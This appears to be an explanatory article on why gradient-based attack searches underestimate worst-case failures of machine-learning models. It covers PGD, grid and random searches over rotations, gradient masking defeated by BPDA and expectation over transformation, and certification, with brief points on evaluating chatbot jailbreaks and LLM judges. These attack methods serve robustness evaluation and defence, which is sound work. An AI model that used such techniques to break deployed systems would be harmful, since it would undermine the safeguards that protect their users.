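# When gradient-based attack search underestimates a model's worst-case failures

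## What an attack search can and cannot show about the worst case

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a machine-learning model fail. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) recount in *Adversarial Examples* that in 2004, before the term existed, researchers got past simple spam filters by editing the text of emails. About ten years later, researchers discovered that neural networks for recognising images change their answer after alterations too small for a person to see.

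An ordinary test measures a model's average performance over a sample of inputs. A developer who worries about rare and serious failures, such as a car misreading a stop sign or a chatbot being talked into helping with a crime, wants to know about the worst input a determined person could supply. So the tester runs an attack search, a procedure that looks through the permitted inputs for one on which the model fails. Many of these searches use the gradient, which shows how the model's error would respond to a small change in each part of the input.

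When a search doesn't find a particular kind of failure, either the model doesn't have it or the search missed it. Gradient-guided searches have missed failures that a simple grid search, a random search or a person later found, and the gap was sometimes very wide.

### The allowed set and the worst-case loss

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a neural network as a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and passes the results through a simple function. A popular function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, computes one score per category and picks the category with the highest score.

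A loss function L turns the output into a single number that grows as the output gets worse. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training and attacks mostly use smoother losses such as cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right category.

A tester asking about the worst case must also specify what the attacker may do. The allowed set S contains every input the attacker may use under those rules. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a box around the original image, in which each pixel value may change by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, papers often set ε to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A different allowed set might contain every rotation of the image up to 30 degrees.

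For a model f and an input whose right answer is y, the worst-case loss is then

$$\max_{x' \in S} L(f(x'), y).$$

With the 0-1 loss, the maximum loss over S is 1 if the model gets any input in S wrong, and 0 otherwise. The model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this maximum is 0.

### Why nobody can simply compute the maximum

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each may take 17 values (8 steps down, 8 up, or no change), the box contains about $10^{3780}$ images, slightly fewer if some pixels are already close to black or white. Trying them all is infeasible, so any method has to exploit the shape of the function, which for a neural network is irregular, with many separate peaks.

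Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets a given condition is NP-complete. They showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of constraints, into a network that has a qualifying input exactly when the problem has a solution. A fast method for all networks would therefore give a fast method for all 3-SAT problems, and no such method is known. Running the network once on a failing input is enough to demonstrate the failure, but nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof for every network that has no failing input.

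Programs called verifiers attempt such demonstrations. *Complete* verifiers split the problem into cases, whose number can grow exponentially. *Incomplete* ones, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, use an approximation that takes less computation but does not guarantee a definite answer. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how well complete verifiers now perform. The winning tool ran 60,000 checks on six small image classifiers, all trained with certification in mind, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the checks on one network. The competition's largest network has 138 million parameters, though some of the checks on it vary only one pixel. The competition's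 dedicated test of vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, uses two networks of under 80,000 parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters. For them, and for most image models in use, testers fall back on attack search.

### One-sided evidence

Suppose a search returns some input $x_A$ from the allowed set. The loss there cannot exceed the maximum over the set, because $x_A$ is one of the candidates:

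$$L(f(x_A), y) \le \max_{x' \in S} L(f(x'), y).$$

The loss that an attack search finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because some of the images that the search failed to break may still be breakable. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with ordinary testing, where the average loss on fresh data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. A larger test set reduces sampling noise but does not remove the search's bias toward overestimating robustness.

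Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right. Attack A breaks 40 of the 90, which leaves a robust accuracy of 50%, and attack B breaks 35, which leaves 55%. If 25 images fell to both attacks, then 40 + 35 − 25 = 50 different images fell to at least one, and the robust accuracy is 40%. An attacker needs only one method to work on each image, so the tester should count every image that either attack breaks. Reporting only A's figure or averaging the two would overstate robustness. How much B adds depends on how many images it breaks that A does not, which is 10 here. If there were none, running B would not change the result.

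Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard test, AutoAttack, on this principle. It joins three attacks that use gradients to one, Square Attack, that makes random changes and looks only at the output scores. One CIFAR-10 defence shows what the mixture is for. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The three gradient attacks left 39.99%, 32.34% and 79.28%, the last being the accuracy with no attack at all. Square Attack left 20.44%, and the union of the four left 18.50%. (If a model answers partly at random, a single success may be a fluke, and for such models Croce and Hein took the attack with the best average over five runs on each image.)

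Across 49 models without a random component, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The new figures were also upper bounds on robust accuracy. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built another mixture of attacks, ran it on 45 leading defences and found lower robust accuracy than the best known evaluation for 29 of them.

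An attack search alone gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a verifier can occasionally prove a lower bound. For one classifier of handwritten digits in Croce and Hein's study, a proof guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and the accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. A better attack could therefore lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.64 points.

### How projected gradient descent works

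The derivative of the loss with respect to a pixel is a slope, closely approximated by making a tiny change to the pixel and dividing the resulting change in the loss by the size of the change to the pixel. The gradient is the list of all these slopes, 3,072 of them for a CIFAR-10 image. Estimating them one pixel at a time would take thousands of runs of the network. Because a network is a chain of simple functions, back-propagation can use the chain rule to compute every slope in a single backward pass from the loss to the input. Training uses back-propagation to find slopes for the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, whereas a gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase it.

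The standard gradient attack on images is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the version of Mądry and colleagues it goes as follows.

1. Start at a random point in the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, upwards if its slope is positive and downwards if it is negative.
3. If a pixel has left its permitted range, put it back at the nearest edge. This is the projection.
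4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds. Then restart from a new random point, and keep the worst result over all restarts.

In symbols, with Π for the projection onto S, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\right).$$

Consider a pixel with an original value of 120 and ε = 8, so that it may range from 112 to 128. Say the random start puts it at 125, the step is 2 and the slope stays positive. It moves to 127, then to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. The attack uses only the sign of the slope because each pixel has its own allowance. If the loss were a straight incline, the best move would spend every allowance in full, however gentle the slope. (The attack climbs, despite its name. It descends on the negative of the loss.)

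A gradient describes the loss only very close to a point, so PGD ends up on a peak uphill from where it started. Restarting from other points can reach other peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this helps by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The runs ended on peaks that were far apart but nearly the same height, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they said the experiment does not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss. For example, if only one starting point in a billion leads uphill to a certain peak, 100,000 restarts have about a 0.01% chance of reaching it.

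The conjecture has held up fairly well for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, since later attacks lowered their measured accuracy only modestly. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein reduced accuracy under attack from 47.04% to 44.04%. On handwritten digits, their two improved versions of PGD each left accuracy at 90.57%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left it at 88.56%.

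PGD can also underperform for mundane reasons. Croce and Hein found that its results depend heavily on the step size, which most users fix in advance, and that the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations. Most of the iterations in a thousand-iteration PGD run may therefore add little.

### What the attacker can see

PGD requires the model's weights because back-propagation runs through them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with the weights (white-box access) can compute any gradient. An attacker with output scores can submit inputs and see the probability of every category or next word. An attacker with only final answers sees a label or a piece of text, roughly as a user of a commercial chatbot does. Security writers call the two weaker levels black-box. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds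 a "gray-box" range for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights.

Black-box searches come in several kinds:

- A grid search tries evenly spaced points across the allowed set, which is practical for two or three dimensions and impossible for 3,072.
- A random search draws inputs or changes at random and keeps those that raise the loss.
- An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, mutates and recombines the best of them, and discards the rest.
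- A learned search trains a second model, often a language model, to write attacks, and rewards it for the ones that work.

People are a further kind of search, and with language models a good one.

More access can never weaken the best available attack, because someone who has the weights can also run every black-box search. NIST therefore gives testing a system against worst-case adversaries as the main reason to study white-box attacks. Having the weights doesn't guarantee that a *gradient* attack will beat a black-box one, though testers have often assumed it does. Croce and Hein complained that most papers on image defences relied on the gradient attack PGD or something weaker. For language models, Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text.

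### The search gap

The search gap is the difference between the true worst case in the allowed set and the worst case that a given search found. Uesato and colleagues, who call it the model's "obscurity" to an attack, point out that nobody can compute it without knowing the true worst case, but that a second, stronger search gives a lower bound. When they attacked an image defence named PixelDefend, accuracy fell from 75% under the original evaluation to below 10%, so the original search gap was at least 65 points. On a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, the same approach established only that the gap was above zero. This is limited good news, because a lower bound near zero doesn't rule out a large gap.

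A model can also look safer than it is if the set of inputs allowed to the attacker leaves out real threats, and a better search within that set cannot fix this. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this error from those a tester makes when searching within the set, by choosing a poor loss or using a fallible optimiser. For example, a perfect search over small changes to each pixel would not show whether the model fails on a rotated photograph. The set is hard to define for language models because researchers often let the attacker use any prompt, as the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) observes.

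The other error comes from the judge, the program or person that decides whether an output counts as a failure. An image classifier's output can be checked against a label, but the judge of a chatbot's reply is often another language model, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found such judges, on average, no better than a coin flip on the outputs that attacks produce. A judge that misses harmful outputs makes the model look safer than it is. Flagging harmless outputs is a worse error, because the lower bound holds only if every counted failure is real and lies inside the allowed set. Earlier rounds of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to meet the limits exactly.

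A published failure rate thus depends on the whole evaluation setup. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists the parts of that setup as the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, and notes that changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

The search itself can underestimate the worst case for several reasons. The loss may have many local maxima, and PGD may stop at a low one. This happens when the attacker may only rotate and shift an image, and a coarse grid search works better there. A model may also mask its gradients, for example by making them vanish or adding noise to them, which makes failing inputs harder to find but does not remove them. In text, an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, as it can a pixel's brightness, so the gradient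 may point towards inputs that do not exist. Greedy coordinate gradient, the best-known gradient attack on language models, is an attempt to work around this.

Finally, the search may miss a failure because it maximises a surrogate objective, a quantity that is easy to optimise and stands in for the failure that the tester cares about. Cross-entropy is a surrogate for misclassification. Suppose that at one point in the allowed set a classifier gives a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.40 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.30 for fox, and at another point 0.45 for cat, 0.50 for dog and 0.05 for fox. An attack that maximises cross-entropy prefers the first point (0.92 against 0.80), where the answer is still "cat", to the second, where the picture is misclassified. Xia and colleagues observed this pattern in real attacks on CIFAR-10, some of which raised the loss as much as successful attacks did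 but never changed the answer. Better surrogates are available for image classifiers, but harm in a chatbot's reply is much harder to express as a differentiable quantity. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, note that a common substitute, the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to the request, is insensitive to whether the rest of the reply is harmful.

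## Rotations and translations: where a grid beats the gradient

PGD's reputation comes from allowed sets that let the attacker change each pixel a little. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tried it on a set that looks much easier. The attacker may only rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, as a tilted or badly aimed camera might. Three numbers, the angle and the two shifts, describe every input in this set, so a tester can search a grid that covers the whole set and compare the gradient attack with the result.

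### The transformation and the three searches

The three numbers are an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to (u′, v′), where

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

A rotation by 30 degrees, for example, moves a pixel 10 places to the right of the centre to (8.66, 5), which falls between two pixels of the new image. Software therefore works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it finds the point in the old image that lands there and blends the pixels around that point, giving closer ones more weight. If the point lies 30% of the way from a pixel of brightness 100 to a neighbour of brightness 200, the new pixel has brightness 130.

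A slightly different angle moves the point slightly and changes the blend slightly, so each pixel $x_i$ of the new image has a slope with respect to the angle. Back-propagation supplies the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and the chain rule joins the two:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \theta}.$$

The shifts work the same way. The gradient for a CIFAR-10 image now has 3 entries instead of 3,072, and PGD can follow it as before.

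Engstrom and colleagues compared three searches:

- The gradient attack starts from a random angle and shift and takes 200 steps of PGD, each 1% of the parameter's range.
- Worst-of-10 draws ten random combinations of angle and shift and keeps the one on which the model does worst.
- The grid search tries 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 images.

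### How much the gradient attack missed

The comparison covered MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (larger photographs). The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a classifier with standard training on each dataset. The second column shows accuracy under a single random rotation and shift, with no search.

| | Untransformed | One random draw | Gradient attack | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
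|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| ImageNet | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |

A tester who ran only the gradient attack on the standard CIFAR-10 classifier would have reported a robust accuracy of about 63%, when the true figure was below 3%. The search gap was at least 60 points on CIFAR-10, 54 on MNIST and 32 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as one random draw. Engstrom and colleagues ran all three searches on 13 models, including some whose training was meant to make them more robust. On every model, ten random draws beat the gradient attack, and the grid beat both.

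Rotating a photograph cuts off its corners, so some of these failures could be pictures missing the important part. To check, Engstrom and colleagues first put a black border around each image, wide enough that nothing fell outside the frame, and retrained the models on the padded images. The grid search still reduced the standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 6.55%. On ImageNet it reduced accuracy to 15.38%, lower than without the border.

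### Peaks, plateaus and scattered angles

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few images against the angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces have many peaks, many of them low, so gradient ascent from a random start can easily end at one where the classifier is still correct. The MNIST surfaces have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the slope is too close to zero to guide the attack.

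They also rotated 50 random ImageNet images through the whole range of angles and recorded where the classifier failed. The failures fell in separate ranges of angles. For example, the classifier might fail on an image at −20 degrees, get it right at −10 and fail again at 5. An attack that starts at −10 and follows the gradient may have to pass through angles with lower loss before it can reach either failure, but PGD is designed to move only toward higher loss.

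Most images failed at only a few grid points, but a sizeable minority failed at 20% or more. This explains why ten random draws did so well. If a fifth of all combinations fool the classifier, the chance that at least one of ten draws fools it is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, about 89%. If only one of the 775 grid points fools it, ten draws from the grid would find that point about 1.3% of the time.

### Why three dimensions can be harder than thousands

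In the pixel box, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from different starting points reached local maxima with nearly the same loss, so it hardly mattered which one an attack found. It matters a great deal with rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the uneven loss surface becomes a serious obstacle because these transformations have so few parameters, but they did not test this conjecture, for instance by adding parameters and checking whether the gradient attack improved.

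There is a fairly intuitive argument that gradient search gets stuck more easily on rotations and translations than on pixel changes. Gradient ascent gets stuck only where no available direction increases the loss. An attacker who can adjust thousands of pixels can usually still find such a direction, while one who can adjust only an angle and two shifts soon runs out of directions to try.

The chain-rule formula suggests a further reason, which Engstrom and colleagues do not give. In the pixel box, the attacker picks a direction for each pixel separately, so the contributions all add up and a small step raises the loss by about $\varepsilon \sum_i |\partial L/\partial x_i|$. Rotating the image changes all the pixels together, and some of those changes raise the loss while others lower it, so they partly cancel. The remaining slope may be weak and a poor guide to the loss five degrees further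 on, where most pixels show a different part of the picture.

Low dimension can't fully explain why the grid beats the gradient, since a gradient search could easily climb a surface with one smooth hill in three dimensions. But low dimension does make the grid practical. Each additional parameter with five values multiplies the number of images by five, so ten such parameters would need almost 10 million images per test picture.

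### Wrong rankings, and a free sanity check

The gradient attack overstates some models' robustness more than others', so it can misrank them. On MNIST, a model trained against pixel-changing PGD attacks scored slightly higher than the standard model under the gradient attack, at 81.23% against 79.84%. Under the grid search, it scored 1.20% and the standard model 26.02%. A developer who relied on the gradient attack to choose between them would have picked the less robust model. Ten random draws were enough to rank them correctly, with the PGD-trained model at 51.18% and the standard model at 73.32%.

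On CIFAR-10 the error ran in the opposite direction. The grid search reduced the standard model to 2.80% accuracy and the pixel-trained model to 6.02%, but the gradient attack reduced them only to 62.69% and 33.24%, which made the standard model look much more robust. Training against pixel changes may smooth the loss surface and so make the gradient more useful, but Engstrom and colleagues did not investigate this.

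With another of the paper's models, a tester might notice that the search had failed without running a better one. This ImageNet classifier was trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, within the same limits as the attack. Its accuracy was 65.96% on untransformed images and 66.05% under the gradient attack. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy here, because the allowed set includes the untransformed image (zero rotation, zero shift). For some images, then, the attack did worse than making no change. The likely reason is that the attack starts from a random transformation, and the classifier was more accurate on randomly transformed images (68.60%) than on untransformed ones. The attack's 200 steps did not quite make up the difference. Grid search reduced accuracy to 32.90%.

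However, passing this check means little. A related model trained on a slightly wider range of transformations had 66.19% accuracy on untransformed images and 66.14% under the gradient attack. Nothing looked wrong, but the grid search lowered its accuracy to 33.86%.

Grid search also changed the assessment of defences. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training data raised accuracy under grid search from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10, but by less than 3 points on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues did better by drawing ten random transformations of each training image and training on the one with the highest loss, which gave 69% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on ImageNet. When the classifier also took a majority vote over several random transformations of its input, the best models reached 82% and 56%.

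### Would a better-tuned attack close the gap?

The gradient attack in this comparison used one random start and one step size, and Engstrom and colleagues don't report testing others. Since PGD is sensitive to both, poor tuning could explain some of the gap.

Restarts would help. Ten PGD runs start from ten random draws, so an attack that uses ten restarts and keeps the worst image it visits is at least as strong as worst-of-10 on the same draws. On CIFAR-10, that alone would lower the accuracy from about 63% to about 20%. But most of the improvement would then come from the random starts, and it is unknown how much of the remaining gap to 2.80% the gradient steps would close. The step size did not keep the attack from covering enough distance, since 200 steps of 1% can cross the whole range twice. Larger steps might jump over some low peaks, but they wouldn't show where the high ones are.

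Differences in compute don't explain the result either. A gradient step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, while a grid point needs only a forward pass. Engstrom and colleagues report that replacing one forward pass with ten made training about six times slower, which implies that a backward pass takes roughly as much compute as a forward one. On that estimate, the gradient attack used the equivalent of about 400 forward passes per image and the grid used 775. The grid therefore used about twice as much compute, but worst-of-10 used a fortieth as much as the gradient attack and still beat it.

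A second group found the same weakness in PGD. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) ran PGD and the 775-point grid on models trained against PGD rotations and shifts. One CIFAR-10 model scored 91.83% on untransformed images, 89.87% under PGD and 69.74% under the grid. Models trained this way may have learned to resist PGD in particular, so this is weaker evidence about undefended models than the original comparison.

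PGD was still useful for generating training examples, even though it was far too weak to certify the trained model. Combined with a penalty for changing the output when the image moves, it produced some of the highest grid accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured, up to about 79% on CIFAR-10.

### Failures between the grid points

The grid is also an attack search, so its accuracies are only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy. Neighbouring points on the 775-point grid are 2 degrees apart in angle and 1.5 pixels apart in shift on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where the attacker may shift the image by up to 24 pixels in each direction, they are 12 pixels apart in shift.

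Yang and colleagues repeated some of their tests on a finer grid of 7,500 points, with 10 values for each shift and 75 for the angle. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points, with the largest drop on CIFAR-10, from 68.14% to 65.69%. These drops are small compared with a gap of 60 percentage points, so the coarse grid was good enough to show that the gradient attack underestimated failures. But every model in this check had trained on worst-of-10 transformations, and the check did not include ImageNet, which had the widest grid spacing.

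There is some evidence that a grid misses failures on ImageNet. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced GeoRobust, a black-box search that divides the range of transformations into boxes and runs the classifier at the centre of each. It then subdivides the boxes most likely to contain a worse transformation, either because the centre is already close to a failure or because the box is large and unexplored. On one ImageNet classifier, with shifts of up to 22.4 pixels, accuracy was 59% under the grid search and 57% under GeoRobust. The two searches tied with rotations alone and with rotation, shift and scaling combined.

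Wang and colleagues also compute a bound on how bad the remaining failures could be, but they infer it from the steepest slopes found so far. A narrow spike between the sampled points could exceed it.

Ruling out such a spike requires a proof that covers every angle in between. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) provide such proofs with DeepG, a system they describe in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. DeepG splits the range of transformations into small pieces and, within each piece, bounds the brightness of every pixel between two straight lines. Their worked example follows one pixel of a digit as the angle φ goes from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees).

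1. DeepG samples a few angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians the pixel has brightness 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. It fits a line that runs as close as possible below these five points, here 1.07 − 0.90φ. Between the samples the true curve may still dip under the line.
3. It computes a limit on how fast the brightness can change with the angle, and uses it to prove that the curve never dips more than 0.10 below the line. Lowering the line by that amount gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid lower bound at every angle in the piece.
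4. It finds an upper line in the same way, does this for all pixels, and hands the result to a verifier, which tries to prove that the classifier gets every image between the lines right.

The space between the lines contains all the real rotations, but also many images that no rotation could produce. The verifier may therefore fail to prove robustness for a safe image, which leaves some images neither broken nor certified. With CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, 100 random draws broke 10.8% of the images that the classifier had originally got right, and DeepG certified 87.8%, so the random search can have missed failures on at most the remaining 1.4%. With MNIST shifts of up to 2 pixels, the random search broke 1.0% and DeepG certified 77.0%, so it could have missed failures on up to 22%.

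Since then certification has become much faster. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, made a verifier fast enough to use during training. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, rewrote DeepG's calculations for graphics processors and cut the time for one MNIST image from 211 seconds to 0.4. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, they certified 98 of 100 digits, which is every digit the network classified correctly. No search over those angles can find a failure on any of the 98. The proof depended on cutting the range into 1-degree pieces. With 6-degree pieces, the same method certified only 86 of the same 100 digits on the same network.

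Proofs are still limited on harder problems. Cohen and colleagues certified 65 of 100 CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees; the network classified 74 correctly without rotation. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they certified 18 of 100 for rotations of up to 5 degrees. They also treated one kind of transformation at a time, so these proofs do not cover the combination of rotations and shifts that reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 2.80%.

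### Newer vision models

Larger image classifiers were more robust than the early ones but still lost substantial accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers in 2023 with rotation, shift and scaling combined. The best model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 65.6%, and a standard vision transformer's fell from 81.4% to 41.2%.

Many current systems are vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, and they still have difficulty with geometry. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) asked such models whether two pictures show the same object after a rotation or a change of size. The models were nearly perfect on photographs and art but much worse on sketches and symbols, particularly with rotation. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that even mild stretching or resampling of an image often harms their performance more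 than noise or colour changes that look far worse to a person.

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, come closest to a worst-case test. They shifted each image in eight ways and asked the small open model Qwen3-VL-2B the same multiple-choice question each time. A single shift changed the answer 6.2% of the time, but at least one of the eight changed it for 16.8% of images. If the changes had been independent, that second figure would have been about 40%, so the changes are concentrated in a minority of images. Nearly half of the changes between right and wrong answers were corrections, so these figures measure instability more than lost accuracy. Larger models in the same families were no more stable.

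Wani and colleagues also ran PGD on the pixels, where it succeeded in over 79% of attempts. They did not run it on the shifts and rotations, so their results don't show how far a gradient attack would fall short of a grid on a vision-language model.

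## Masked gradients: when the model hides the direction of attack

With rotations, PGD had correct gradients but failed because the loss surface had many low peaks. A gradient attack can also fail because the gradients at a point are zero, random or misleading, even though a failing input lies close by. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, adopt an earlier definition, under which a defence masks gradients if it "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples.

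Masking and rough loss surfaces call for different fixes. A tester can often undo masking by computing the slope in another way, without changing any of the model's answers. If the slopes are correct but the surface is rough, the tester needs more starting points or another kind of search. The distinction is not always clear, because some training methods roughen the loss surface without making the model much more robust, and some researchers count that as masking too.

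### A model that rounds its input

Consider a model that takes a single input x between 0 and 1 and rounds it to the nearest tenth, r. Its loss is 1 − (r − 0.7)², which is highest at r = 0.7. As a function of x, the loss is a step function, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps (0.05, 0.15 and so on), where it is undefined. If PGD starts at 0.32, it never moves, because the gradient there is zero. But r has only eleven possible values, so evaluating the model at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 will find the maximum.

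There are two other ways to find it:

- **A stand-in gradient.** The tester runs the model as it is, but computes the slope as if rounding had left x unchanged. The slope is then −2(r − 0.7), which is 0.8 at the start. Steps of 0.1 lead to 0.42, 0.52, 0.62 and 0.72, where r is 0.7 and the loss is at its maximum.
- **A finite difference.** The tester compares the loss at 0.42 (0.91) with the loss at 0.22 (0.75) and divides by the distance, which also gives a slope of 0.8. The two points must be far enough apart. The losses at 0.33 and 0.31 are equal, because both inputs round to 0.3.

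Trying every value is practical only because there is one input. The other two methods can also be used on images, and most of the attacks that exposed masked gradients are versions of them.

### Three kinds of masking, and how many defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with unproven claims of robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masking that follows from the design of the defence, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients and divide into three kinds.

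*Shattered gradients* are missing or incorrect, usually because some step of the defence has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and most tiny changes in brightness leave the row unchanged. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training (training on attacked images) and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth ramp when back-propagating, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so the encoding had made the model less robust, probably because the designers had trained it against an attack too weak to find the failures.

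This technique, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), uses the stand-in only to compute the slope. When Athalye and colleagues also used a stand-in for the forward pass, the attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend, because it was then targeting a different model.

Defences that act at random produce *stochastic gradients*, where a gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next. One such defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture before classifying it. Its designers had tested it with an attack on a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy on images the classifier originally got right. They had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random draws at each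 step, a method called expectation over transformation. Accuracy fell to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long chains of computation, because back-propagation multiplies many factors together. If each of 100 stages halves the gradient, only about $10^{-30}$ of it reaches the input. PixelDefend creates such a chain by using a model of what natural images look like to clean up each picture, one pixel at a time, before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues replaced the cleaning step with a stand-in that leaves the image unchanged and reduced accuracy to 9%.

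Athalye and colleagues overcame six of the seven defences completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%. The seventh, Defense-GAN, uses an image generator to clean images of handwritten digits, and the attack succeeded on 45% of them. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and the researchers could not reduce the accuracy of either below the claimed figure.

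### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect masked gradients:

- An attack that takes one gradient step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. (With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture altogether.)
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
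- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

*Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 study of classifiers for reading ballots, reports that an improved version of PGD did not become steadily more effective on one network as the permitted change grew.

In each case, a search that should be at least as strong has done worse than a weaker one. This is good evidence that the gradient attack has failed, but it doesn't identify the cause. For example, ten random rotations beat 200 steps of PGD on ordinary classifiers whose gradients weren't masked. Passing all five checks doesn't rule out masking either, and Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case.

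### Attacks transferred from another model

Training can also produce masking unintentionally. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and others had earlier trained on images altered by a single gradient step. This training rewards low loss on the altered images, which a model can achieve either by becoming robust or by changing so that a single gradient step produces images that don't fool it.

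To find out which had happened, they tested the classifier on adversarial images computed on other classifiers. Such attacks don't depend on the target's gradients, and they often transfer because different models tend to make the same mistakes. The classifier's error rate was 22.0% on unaltered images, 26.6% under a single-step attack computed on the classifier itself, and 40.8% under the worst transferred attack. The single-step result had therefore made the defence look more successful than it was.

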